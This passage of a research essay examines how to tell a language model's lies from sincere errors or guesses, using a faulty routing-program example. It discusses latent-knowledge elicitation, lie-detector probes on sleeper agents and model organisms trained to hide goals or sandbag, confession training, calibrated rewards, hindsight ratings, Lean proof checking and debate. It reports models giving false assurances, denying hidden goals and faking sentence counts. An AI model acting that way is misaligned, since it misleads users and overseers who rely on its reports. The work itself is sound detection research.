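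So in fraud law a speaker with no belief is in the same position as a liar, unlike a speaker who is sincerely wrong. By analogy, the routing assurance would be reckless. But a court deals with people and companies, and nobody at the company that built the model has ever seen the program. The company does make general claims about its product. Wachter and colleagues quote Microsoft's description of its Bing chatbot as being like a research assistant, alongside a notice that AI can make mistakes. A company that advertised its assistant's code as reliable, without caring whether it was, would come closer to the recklessness Lord Herschell described.

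The year after the judgment, Parliament passed the Directors Liability Act, which made directors liable for untrue statements in a prospectus unless they could show they had reasonable grounds for believing them. An honest belief was no longer enough. The concept of negligent falsehood extends a similar idea to AI systems.

### What is lost when belief is dropped

The definitions divide the four possible explanations of the routing assurance differently:

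| | Lie | Error | Known guess | No settled belief |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Traditional definition of lying | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ward and colleagues, if the model intends the approval | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fraud in *Derry v Peek*, by analogy | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Park and colleagues, if it is part of a pattern | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lang and colleagues, if overestimation and approval both rise | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
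| Negligent falsehood, if current systems could have spotted the fault | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The definitions that are easiest to apply to a model don't distinguish a sincere mistake from a lie, but anyone trying to fix the model needs that distinction. A model that sincerely believes its faulty program works needs better information, but more information won't help one that has already found the fault and needs a reason to report it.

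The difference also affects what the model is likely to do next. If it is hiding a fault, it has a reason to steer the reviewer away from testing on a city map, perhaps by suggesting that small tests are enough. A model with no belief about the program lacks that reason, though it might still discourage testing because reviewers like to finish early.

Definitions that require a false belief in the listener also exclude lucky guesses. Suppose the model had no belief about the program, and the program happened to work in every city. The assurance would be true, so it would not count as deceptive under Park and colleagues' definition or raise the overestimation that Lang and colleagues measure. Yet the model would give the same assurance about its next program, which might fail. The assurance would still be dishonest by Evans and colleagues' definition, because the model asserted something it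 did not believe. It might also be negligent by their standard, which depends on how likely a statement was to be false.

How much these losses matter depends on the decision. The delivery company can reject the routing program without knowing what the model believed, because the program fails on city maps. But the model's beliefs matter a great deal if the company is deciding whether to let the same model report on its own security tests. A model that found the fault and concealed it might also conceal what it finds in the next test, while a model that didn't know the program failed on city maps might still report a failed test accurately when it has the result.

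## What latent-knowledge elicitation and lie detectors can and cannot find

A delivery company that suspects its model of concealing a fault in a routing program could try two kinds of tool. Elicitation methods train a model to report what it knows, and lie detectors look for signs that its output contradicts what it believes. Researchers designed both for models that know the answer, but a model can report that a faulty program works without knowing whether it does.

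### The guarded diamond

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a building called the SmartVault. The system operates the building's defenses in ways too complicated for its owners to follow, but they can watch the diamond on camera. The system relies on a predictor, a model that takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system picks actions whose predicted footage people would approve of.

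The footage can look good even when the diamond isn't safe. Some actions might leave a fake on the pedestal, or a camera that keeps showing the diamond after it is gone. If the predictor gets the footage right because it predicts that someone will tamper with the camera, it contains the information the owners need. Christiano and colleagues propose attaching a reporter to extract that information. The reporter is an extra output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

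The obvious way to train the reporter is on scenes that people can label with confidence, in the hope that it will also answer honestly about harder ones. But two very different reporters would do equally well in this training:

- A direct translator takes what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- A human simulator takes the predicted footage and works out what a person watching it would conclude.

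When a theft would fool people but not the predictor, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. If some of the labels are wrong, training favors the human simulator, because the simulator copies the mistakes while the direct translator is penalized for correct answers. RLHF creates a similar incentive when it rewards a model for saying whatever reviewers are likely to conclude about its routing program.

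Christiano and colleagues considered several ways to favor the direct translator and looked for cases where each would fail. One proposal was to penalize complicated reporters, since a human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But if the predictor represents the world in a vast and unfamiliar way, translating that representation could be even more complicated. Another proposal was to have one person operate the vault, try to fool the others and label the results. A reporter could pass that test by simulating a more thorough observer, and it would still miss tricks that depend on physics no human understands. Even so, Christiano put the chance that even the worst case has a solution at about 50%.

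Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove part of this argument in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They show that training based only on feedback about an agent's behavior cannot guarantee that the agent is honest, even if all the feedback is correct, because an agent that simulates its evaluators could earn the same feedback as an honest one. The theorem doesn't show that such training usually fails, and it doesn't rule out methods that use the agent's internals, which Christiano and colleagues already thought would be necessary.

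### A predictor with no information about the diamond

Suppose instead that the thief leaves a fake so good that the predictor can't tell it from the real diamond. By Bayes' rule, the footage changes the predictor's odds that the diamond is still there as follows:

odds after the footage = odds before × P(footage | diamond) / P(footage | fake)

The footage is equally likely in both cases, so the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same. If the predictor started at 90%, it is still at 90%, and a perfect direct translator can report nothing better:

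| What the thief does | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|--|--|--|
| Takes the diamond in full view | The diamond is gone | The diamond is gone |
| Leaves a fake that fools people but not the predictor | The diamond is gone | The diamond is safe |
| Leaves a fake that fools the predictor too | 90% likely to be safe | The diamond is safe |

The reporter can be honest and well calibrated when it answers 90% and still be of little help to a particular owner. Among a hundred vaults like this one, about ten would contain a fake, and the reporter would give the same answer for all hundred.

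The predictor might not even have the 90%. Its training rewards accurate footage, and if a swap never affects the footage, tracking the diamond doesn't improve accuracy. When the Alignment Research Center (ARC) announced its report, it described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. If nothing in the AI's model corresponds to the diamond, there is nothing to map. A reporter that had to answer anyway would be like a model with no settled belief.

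Christiano and colleagues do not claim to solve cases where the model does not know the truth. They count a wrong answer as a failure of elicitation only if "the model knows that its answer is wrong". Their goal is a reporter that never gives an answer it clearly knows to be worse than another. One sign that a model knows a fact is that some feature of its computation tracks the fact and helps the model do well in training, which would not happen with an undetectable fake. They also say that if a trick fools the predictor, the direct translator will get the answer wrong too. They write that an AI that is "completely oblivious" to the possibility of an adversary cannot defend people against one.

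One of their appendices shows how an honest reporter would handle partial ignorance. It uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. People see only the number of living cells in each large block, and the predictor keeps every history of the grid that fits those numbers, with a probability for each. To answer whether a pattern is in a certain place, the direct translator adds up the probabilities of the histories that contain it there. If four equally likely histories remain and two contain the pattern there, it reports 50%.

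Friedl and colleagues' main example is an agent that answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. If a capable agent learns that the wind gauge is stuck on "no wind", it ignores the gauge and relies on the other measurements or on how windy it usually is. The developers want it to report its own best guess. But in this setup an answer is just a value, such as "windy", so the agent could honestly report its best guess without revealing whether it was certain or only 51% confident.

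Elicitation that includes probabilities would still be better than a false assurance. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, the policy saw only the start of most stories, so a perfect translator would usually have replaced the policy's confident argument with a probability near 50%. This would have given the evaluators a reason to distrust the argument, but they would still have had to find the answer in the story themselves.

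### A probe that caught a backdoored model but missed convincing errors

Wen and colleagues also tested whether a probe could recognize their model's misleading outputs. They adapted a method that Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues had used on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appears in its prompt. The method takes the difference between the model's activations when it answers "yes" and when it answers "no" to being asked whether it is a helpful AI. This difference defines a direction, and the probe measures how far the activations for later outputs lie along it. Wen and colleagues replaced this calculation with a small neural network and searched for the settings that worked best.

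The probe's AUROC is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen bad output above a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 50%. The probe reached 99.3% on the sleeper agent but did little better than chance on the model trained with RLHF, even with the best settings found.

They concluded that unintended sophistry can be inherently different from misleading behavior that researchers deliberately induce. One possible difference is that their model did not represent its wrong programs as either correct or incorrect, so its activations contained no conflict between its output and what it represented as true. The disputed training code could have contributed, since it cut some problem descriptions short.

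The probe may also have been too weak. It learned from a question about being helpful, and a model that has noticed a bug in its code does not necessarily represent itself as unhelpful. Another possible reason is that the model was small, with only about 7 billion parameters. Later research found that lie detectors tend to work better on more capable models.

The 99.3% figure is also ambiguous. The sleeper agent writes flawed code when it sees a trigger, so a probe could do well by detecting the trigger's effect on the model, even if the model doesn't represent the code as flawed. Smith and colleagues point out that MacDiarmid and colleagues' work suggests the sleeper agent may act on a conditioned reflex. The comparison shows that success on a backdoored model does not carry over to a model trained on approval, but it doesn't show whether either model believed its code was wrong.

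Researchers could narrow down the explanations by showing the RLHF model a failed test of its own program, pressuring it to vouch for the program anyway, and running the probe again. If the probe now detected the false assurance, it would be more likely that the probe originally failed because the model didn't know its program was wrong. If the probe still detected nothing, the problem would more likely be the probe.

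### The labeling problem

To test a lie detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label as lies or honest statements. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers do not yet have good enough examples of strategic deception, because the labels depend on what a model believes and intends. Researchers often get a model to deceive by giving it a deceptive character to play. It is then unclear whether the model is trying to mislead anyone or just following instructions in a piece of fiction. A prompt can also change what the model believes, so an answer that contradicts its earlier ones may be sincere. Researchers can avoid the question of intent by looking only for statements that the model believes are false, but they still need to know what it believes.

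One solution is to test detectors only on questions the model can answer. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) asks a model each question five times in its normal role as a helpful assistant and treats a consistent answer as its "default belief". It discards questions the model gets wrong, because it tests whether detectors can recover knowledge the model demonstrably has. This makes the labels more reliable, but a detector's score on the remaining questions doesn't measure how the detector responds when the model doesn't know the answer.

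Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, look for "knowing falsehoods", statements that a model believes are false. They accept any of three kinds of evidence for a belief:

- Contextual evidence: the text the model is working from clearly supports the belief, for example in a tool's output.
- Neutral elicitation: the model expresses the belief when researchers remove a pressure to state the opposite.
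- Training: the model did well in training that required it to absorb the belief.

By these criteria, an agent states a knowing falsehood if it reports reading a file after getting an error message that the file is missing. So does a shopping assistant that claims an oven has a button when the product record shows that it has no button. If the record is marked "not specified", the assistant would state a knowing falsehood by telling the customer that the record lists a button, but not by saying that the oven has one, unless other evidence showed that the assistant believed it had no button.

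The assurance about the routing program is harder to classify. If the program has never run on a city map, the model has no contextual evidence that it fails there. If the model gives the same assurance when asked neutrally, that answer doesn't reveal a contrary belief either. The model might have learned in training that a search must not stop the first time it reaches the destination, but that does not show that it noticed the mistake in this program.

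### Lie detectors on models with verified beliefs

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tried to make sure that the models they tested had beliefs to contradict. As they point out, a model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. They examined seven families of model organisms that other researchers had trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.

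They therefore trained 13 model organisms of their own, with seven kinds of hidden behavior. Models of one kind deliberately do badly at mathematics in English, those of another fabricate citations when asked about AI safety, and others secretly treat the user as a man or as a woman. All of them deny the behavior when asked directly. The models write out private reasoning before they reply, and the researchers kept only conversations in which the reasoning clearly showed the relevant belief.

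Written reasoning can misrepresent what a model is computing, so the researchers also looked for signs of the belief in new situations. For example, they asked the models with a secret about the user's gender to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb ending depends on the speaker's gender. In these tests, the models built on Qwen 3.5 27B acted on the belief 60% of the time, and those built on the newer Qwen 3.6 27B did so 78% of the time. On 94% of new mathematics questions, the mathematics models reasoned about underperforming.

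Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors. One was another language model that read the reasoning and the reply. The other three did not read the reasoning:

- The Apollo probe reads activations across the whole reply.
- The Did-You-Lie probe reads activations at the moment the model answers "yes" or "no" to a question about whether it lied.
- The unrelated-questions detector asks 50 yes-or-no questions on other matters and looks for a pattern in the probabilities of the answers.

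They first tried the detectors on 31 open models, with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters, that had instructions to lie about trivia. They used only questions that a model answered correctly without such instructions. All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71. But the three that did not read the reasoning did much worse on the model organisms:

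| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, model organisms | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, model organisms |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest statements it leaves alone, so a detector that never flags anything scores 0.50. The Apollo probe scored close to that, although its AUROC of 0.75 means that its scores still separated lies from honest statements fairly well. Part of the problem was therefore that the cutoff, set so that each detector flagged 1% of ordinary replies, did not suit these models.

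The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on models prompted to hide the user's gender, so fine-tuning seems to have made the secret harder for it to detect. The other two did poorly even on the prompted models.

The detector that read the reasoning scored 0.82 on the model organisms, but the test favored it because Cooney and colleagues had kept only lies that were visible in the reasoning. They acknowledge that this problem is partly circular. To show that a model believes the opposite of what it says, researchers must already have some way to detect the lie, so they can build tests only from lies that some method can detect, which leaves out models whose beliefs leave no readable trace.

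Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors may be useful alongside other evidence, but cannot support confident claims about what a model believes. Their result shows a risk of missed lies in particular. The models had passed checks that they held a belief contrary to what they said, so ignorance is a much less likely explanation for these failures than for the failure of Wen and colleagues' probe.

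### Better results when the belief is there

Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results on some of the same model organisms. They trained more elaborate probes on a large collection of knowing falsehoods, mostly ones that contradict something earlier in the conversation. They tested whether the probes could detect when a model was falsely denying a hidden goal. They used seven of AISI's model organisms and one of their own, all built on Qwen 3.6 27B. The probes had no access to the models' reasoning.

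AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five of the eight models. In one comparison, two models each denied having a particular hidden goal, but one of them did have it. A probe distinguished the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC of 99.5%, although the text gave no clue. So one probe's failure does not prove that there was nothing to find.

A much simpler method worked about as well overall. The researchers asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Across the eight models, this method had a median AUROC of 91.3%, compared with 90.8% for the most elaborate probe. Much of the relevant information was therefore available in the models' answer probabilities.

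The researchers trained their own model to steer customers toward renting computing power from a fictional company, Bird Labs, but only when the system prompt described them as enterprise customers. A probe caught 94% of the model's false denials of this hidden goal to enterprise customers, while flagging 2% of honest denials, but it caught only 2% of the same false denials to free-tier customers. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model's free-tier persona may "believe" that it has no hidden goal.

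Their worst result was an AUROC of 63% on the model that underperforms at mathematics. They explain it similarly, arguing that the model may not believe it has the goal when someone asks about it. When they put an example of the hidden behavior into the conversation, AUROC rose to 93%.

That explanation is plausible, but the added example gave the model evidence about its own behavior. The improvement shows that the probe works when the information is present, but it is weaker evidence that the model lacked the belief beforehand. The researchers had also kept only denials that a monitor flagged as lies after reading the model's reasoning, so accepting their explanation means trusting the probe over the reasoning. If researchers treated every miss as a missing belief, no result could count against a detector. Hollinsworth and colleagues did have other evidence, including from a separate tool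 for interpreting activations.

They also note that a probe can only be as accurate as the model's beliefs. Even a perfect lie detector would not flag a model that sincerely believed its faulty routing program worked.

### Detecting that a model does not know

A model without an answer may still contain a signal that the answer is missing, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when a user asked about an invented athlete. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) looked for a general signal of this kind by studying the sentence "I do not know the answer", which is a lie if the model knows the answer and honest if it doesn't.

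Researchers took 60 questions that a large model can answer and 60 that nobody can, such as questions about unrecorded private details of real places. After each question, they inserted the same denials of knowledge as if the model had written them. Because the replies were identical, the average difference in activations between the two sets had to come from the questions. They call this difference a "knowledge direction" and used it to judge denials that models wrote themselves in response to other questions.

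The knowledge direction separated false denials from honest ones with the same wording on two of four models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth. The direction may partly reflect the kind of question, since a program given only the text could distinguish the two sets of questions 95% of the time. Another method, based on the activations of models playing honest and deceptive characters, responded mostly to the wording of the reply rather than to what the model knew.

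Al Zami and colleagues were trying to catch models that pretend not to know an answer. The delivery company, whose model may be pretending to know answers it doesn't, could in principle use the same kind of signal to flag confident answers when the model's activations resemble those for questions it cannot answer.

*Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) gives further evidence that such a signal exists. A probe could detect from a model's internal states that the model did not know certain facts, and the model never correctly answered the questions about them. The models' written answers were a less reliable guide to their ignorance. Llama-3.1 hedged on 51.5% of the questions it could not answer in Arabic but on only 5.0% of those in English.

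The study also found that when a model did not know a fact, a model from a different family did not know it either in 76 to 99% of cases. But most of the facts were unknown to every model, and the overlap was only 1.1 to 1.6 times what chance would produce.

Signals of ignorance can be wrong too, and a detector that relied on them would have missed Haiku's mistake about Andrej Karpathy's papers.

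### When a lie detector finds nothing

If a lie detector finds no lie, the answer may still be wrong. It may match what the model believes, the detector may have missed a lie, or the model may have had no belief for the answer to contradict.

Suppose the company's model vouches for 200 routing programs, and half of them fail on city maps. Suppose also that 10 of the 100 false assurances are lies and the other 90 are errors or guesses. A detector catches 80% of the lies and wrongly flags 1% of everything else:

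| | Number | Flagged | Not flagged |
|--|--|--|--|
| Working programs | 100 | 1 | 99 |
| Faulty programs, model lying | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Faulty programs, error or guess | 90 | about 1 | about 89 |

This would be an excellent lie detector by current standards, but about 91 of the roughly 190 programs it does not flag are faulty. A program that passes has a 52% chance of working, compared with 50% before the company ran the detector. If none of the false assurances were lies, the chance would stay at 50%.

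The company would learn more by combining the lie detector with a measure of the model's uncertainty. If the detector finds no lie, but the model's internal states suggest that it does not know whether the program works, the assurance was probably a guess. If neither method detects a problem, the program may work, or the model may be confidently wrong.

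## Reducing misleading answers when there is no knowledge to elicit

Even if neither a lie detector nor a measure of uncertainty flags the routing program, the delivery company can still run it on a city map. The run produces a fact that neither the model nor the reviewer had. Restoring the missing text in Wen and colleagues' reading task also helped by adding information, since the policy could then read the answer. Many other remedies add no facts about the task. Some get the model to show how unsure it is, so the reviewer knows to check elsewhere. Others only change which outputs earn reward, which can stop training from making errors more convincing but doesn't give the model the knowledge it lacks.

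### Training a model to state its confidence

A penalty for wrong answers can make a model abstain when it is unsure, but someone has to choose how confident it must be before it answers. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train the model to report its confidence instead. After reasoning about a question, the model gives an answer and a number q between 0 and 1, its stated probability that the answer is correct. Its reward is

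R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The subtracted term is the Brier score, a standard measure of how good a forecast was.

Suppose the routing program has a 50% chance of working, and the developers can establish whether it does:

| Stated confidence | Reward if the program works | Reward if it fails | Average reward |
|--|--|--|--|
| 95% | 0.9975 | −0.9025 | 0.0475 |
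| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.09 |

A reward for correctness alone would average 0.5 in every row, so the model would lose nothing by sounding certain. With the penalty, it does best by stating 50%. In general, if an answer has probability p of being right, the average reward works out as

p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero when the stated confidence equals p. The remaining term, p², is larger for answers more likely to be right, so the model has no incentive to give a worse answer just to state its confidence accurately.

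If the reward consisted of the penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that was certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence in it. Some other penalties have the same problem even when developers add a point for correctness. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with an honest 50% confidence would score about −0.19 on average (0.5 + ln 0.5), while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would score 0.

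Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions that each require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of these paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked information it needed.

| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Correct answer gets the higher confidence |
|--|--|--|--|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 54% |
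| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 50% |
| Reward with the confidence penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 69% |

The calibration error is the average gap between the confidence a model states and how often it is right at that confidence. The last column is the AUROC of the stated confidence.

A calibration error of 0.03 does not show that the model can tell which of its answers are guesses. A model could get an error of almost zero by stating 62% confidence in every answer. Its average Brier score would be about 0.24, compared with 0.21 for the trained model, so most of the improvement came from correcting general overconfidence. The rise from 50% to 69% in the last column shows that the model also learned to separate its better answers from its worse ones, though not very well. Users would still benefit, because a stated confidence of 62% warns them that an answer may be wrong much better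 than 99% does.

The reward mattered more than the instructions. Asking the model trained only for correctness to analyze its own uncertainty reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. On six other sets of questions, the error was 0.21 with the new reward, compared with 0.46 for the model trained only for correctness and 0.40 before training. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that an error of 0.21 is still high, and that the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward and also uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning.

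The formula contains c, so developers have to know which answers are correct. If they used reviewers' approval instead, they would train the model to predict approval. In the earlier example of 200 routing programs, half worked, but reviewers approved 77.5% of the 200 after training. A model that couldn't tell the working programs from the faulty ones would score highest by stating 77.5% confidence in each. That figure would accurately predict how often reviewers approve, but a customer would read it as the chance that the program works.

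### Separate reports on whether an answer followed its instructions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a different kind of self-report for tasks without an answer key. After the model answers, a further message asks it for a "confession", in which it lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty. This score doesn't affect the reward for the original answer, so the model loses no reward by reporting that it cut corners.

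OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way. In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model's private reasoning noted that exact counts were hard to ensure and that it should approximate. It then labeled the sentences "(12)" and "(18)" as if it had counted them. Its confession revealed that it had knowingly guessed the labels and had not met the requirement.

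Across tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in an average of 4.4% of cases. OpenAI calculates this as a share of all cases, including those in which the model did nothing wrong. The model would have failed to confess 11% of its violations if it broke instructions in 40% of cases, and 44% if it broke them in only 10%.

The method works much less well when a model is unaware of its error. OpenAI found that almost all the missed confessions occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realize it had made a mistake. This suggests that the model rarely hid violations it had noticed, which is reassuring about lying. But it also means that the remaining failures are mostly ones that self-reports cannot fix.

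OpenAI also trained the model with a weak grader for both the answers and the confessions. The weak grader rated the answers higher as training went on, while a stronger grader rated them less accurate. The confessions, however, became more accurate. OpenAI's explanation is that giving a true account with evidence is usually easier than inventing a coherent false one. That advantage depends on the model having a true account to give. If the model has no information that the routing program fails in cities, reporting that it fully complied is as easy as writing any other report.

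A confession can still help with the routing program. To write it, the model might trace its code again and find the fault, or it might state that it never tested a large map. The reviewer could use that statement even if the model has no view about what such a test would show. OpenAI describes the work as a proof of concept and points out that confessions reveal bad behavior without preventing it.

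### Rating advice after its consequences

Liang and colleagues changed when the evaluator gives the rating, without changing what the assistant knows. Their shopping assistant had learned to make unsupported claims when trained on ratings that simulated customers gave before finding out what they had bought. In RLHS (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), the customer chooses a product, a language model simulates the outcome, such as whether the television has an 8K screen, and only then does the customer rate the conversation.

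Customers of a Llama-2-7B assistant trained on immediate ratings averaged −0.71 on the scale where buying an unsuitable product scores −1 and buying nothing scores 0. When the assistant was trained on hindsight ratings, customers averaged 0.18. In the Llama-3-8B experiments, the assistant's score on a general hallucination test also improved from 0.44 to 0.50, although it was trained only in the shop setting.

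In the trial with 200 people, participants rated the two assistants about equally at the end of each conversation, giving the one trained with hindsight 3.69 out of 5. After buyers learned whether their purchases met their requirements, its rating was 3.71, while the rating of the one trained on immediate satisfaction had dropped by more than a point. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 23% for the assistant trained with hindsight and 64% for the other.

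The method works because the simulated outcome does not depend on what the assistant told the customer. A false assurance that a television has an 8K screen can raise the customer's hopes, but it does not change the television. The simulation does not have to be very accurate. When the small assistant's own model replaced the large model that simulated outcomes, the average score fell from 0.18 to 0.12.

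Hindsight gives the evaluator new information, but the assistant sees the same product record as before. Where the record says "not specified", the assistant still has no answer. What changes is how much a blind assurance earns. Suppose the assistant talks a customer into buying the cheapest microwave oven without knowing whether it has the quick-start button, and the chance that it does is p. If ratings follow the purchase score, the assurance earns on average

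p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

The assistant earns 0 if the customer buys nothing. Immediate ratings can reward it for saying the oven has the button, however unlikely that is, whereas ratings given in hindsight reward this only if the oven is more likely than not to have the button. This removes the worst guesses. But if 80% of ovens have the button, the assistant is still rewarded on average for saying that this one does, and one in five customers will be disappointed.

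Simulation is much harder when nobody knows the outcome. To simulate what happens after the delivery company installs the routing program, a language model would have to work out whether the program finds the shortest route in a city. If the model makes the same mistake as the reviewer, the hindsight rating will match her original one. Records of real deliveries would settle the question, but they arrive later and cost more. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that outcomes involving many stages will need more elaborate simulations.

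### Complete checkers and partial tests

For some tasks, a computer can check whether an output is right, however convincing it looks. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes the largest example so far. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents spent 11 days writing a proof of the theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The proof has about 13 million lines and is written in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check.

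No reviewer could read that many lines, even in ten years. Human checking was slow even for Andrew Wiles's original proof, which he presented in June 1993. Several mathematicians had been examining it for two months when a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, which took a year to repair. Lean accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and from what the proof has already established. It does not accept a confident explanation in place of a missing step, so the false positive rate should be close to zero.

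A model that does not know whether its argument works can also find out by submitting it to a checker like Lean. Training on Lean's results can make wrong proofs less common, but it can do little to make them more persuasive.

People still have to make sure that Lean is checking the right statement, because a flawless proof of a subtly different one would also pass. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, humans wrote only the one-line statement of the goal, and a separate program confirmed that it matched the statement in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean proofs. The finished proof also passed two independent checkers, relied only on Lean's three standard axioms and contained no placeholders for missing steps.

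Those precautions matter because checkers can have bugs. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, presented a bogus proof a few lines long that Lean 4.33.1 marked as correct. The company had found a function for cutting up text whose compiled code gave a different result from its logical definition. The mismatch let the company prove that an empty piece of text was not empty, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction. The bogus proof needed an extra axiom that trusts the compiler, which appeared when the company had Lean list the proof's axioms. Lean's kernel, the small core that checks proofs, was not at fault. Lean's developers fixed the problem within five days.

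A few unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs, give much weaker protection. If a fault affects 5% of inputs, ten random tests will miss it about 60% of the time, and a hundred will miss it less than 1% of the time. But if the fault affects only large maps, a thousand tests on small maps will all miss it. Training makes this worse because it favors faults that the tests miss, as it did in Wen and colleagues' programming task.

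The delivery company could compare the program's routes with those of an established route finder on thousands of maps of all sizes. It could also ask the model for a Lean proof that the program returns the shortest route on every map. No such proof exists for the faulty program. If the model failed to produce one, the company would not know whether the program was wrong or the proof was too hard to find, but it would not be falsely assured that the program was correct. This works because "shortest route" has an exact definition, while nobody has an equally exact definition of a fair summary or good legal advice.

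### Critique and debate

Another model can help the evaluator by pointing out faults when no complete checker exists. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticize code. It caught more bugs than people paid to review the same code, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer that did not exist.

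In a debate, two speakers argue for opposite answers and a judge chooses between them. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 on questions from QuALITY, the collection that Wen and colleagues used. Only the debating models could read the story. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they saw no arguments. In a 2023 study by Julian Michael and colleagues, the debaters were people. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing from a single adviser, who was assigned the wrong answer half the time.

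In both studies the debaters had read the text, so the judges were drawing on the debaters' knowledge. If neither debater knows the answer, how convincing their arguments are won't depend on which answer is right. A rational judge should then end up with the same odds as before the debate, as with the fake diamond that fools the predictor. Actual judges may be less careful. Wen and colleagues' evaluators often approved wrong answers from a policy that mostly had no way of knowing the right one.

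A debate between two models can reveal that neither knows the answer. An opponent that does not know whether a routing program works can ask which maps the other model tested it on, and the reviewer can see that none of them shows a city. But an opponent that has not read the end of a story cannot refute an invented quotation from it.

Critique is more useful when someone can verify the objection. On the third day of the Fermat project, one Claude agent planned an argument that assumed certain fractions had bounded denominators. After another agent objected, the first worked through an example, found that the denominators grew without limit, and dropped the plan. Anthropic reports that agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and that this caught several false statements early. If the critics had missed a false statement, Lean would still not have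 accepted a proof of it.

### When the experts may not know either

AI safety research includes many questions that neither a checker nor an expert can settle. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gives detecting deception in models as an example, because it depends on working out what a model believes and intends. The paper's benchmark tests whether models can judge research proposals as experienced researchers do.

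Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers assessed each proposal, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that a researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. Other researchers scored the same proposal higher an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of the pairs. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so 60% is barely distinguishable from chance. The other leading models tested scored as low as 41%, all within the range that guessing could produce.

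Some of the models' verdicts do not seem to reflect a settled belief. Reversing the order of the two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they were instructed not to. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, removing the question improved the models' accuracy by 17 points.

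The researchers' discussions show that talking can achieve little when nobody is sure. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion. Among judgments made with strong confidence, agreement rose from 59% before the discussions to 68% afterwards. Across all judgments, it went from 53% to 49%, about what chance would give. The 68% figure comes from only 65 comparisons, so the improvement could partly be luck. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, which may be too little to form a considered opinion.

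A larger problem is that the benchmark's answer key consists of researchers' preferences. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which led to better research. If the researchers prefer a proposal that would fail, a model that correctly chooses the other one loses a point. Training a model on these preferences would again reward it for approval, though from better evaluators. The model could learn to recognize what experienced researchers like without getting better at judging what will work.

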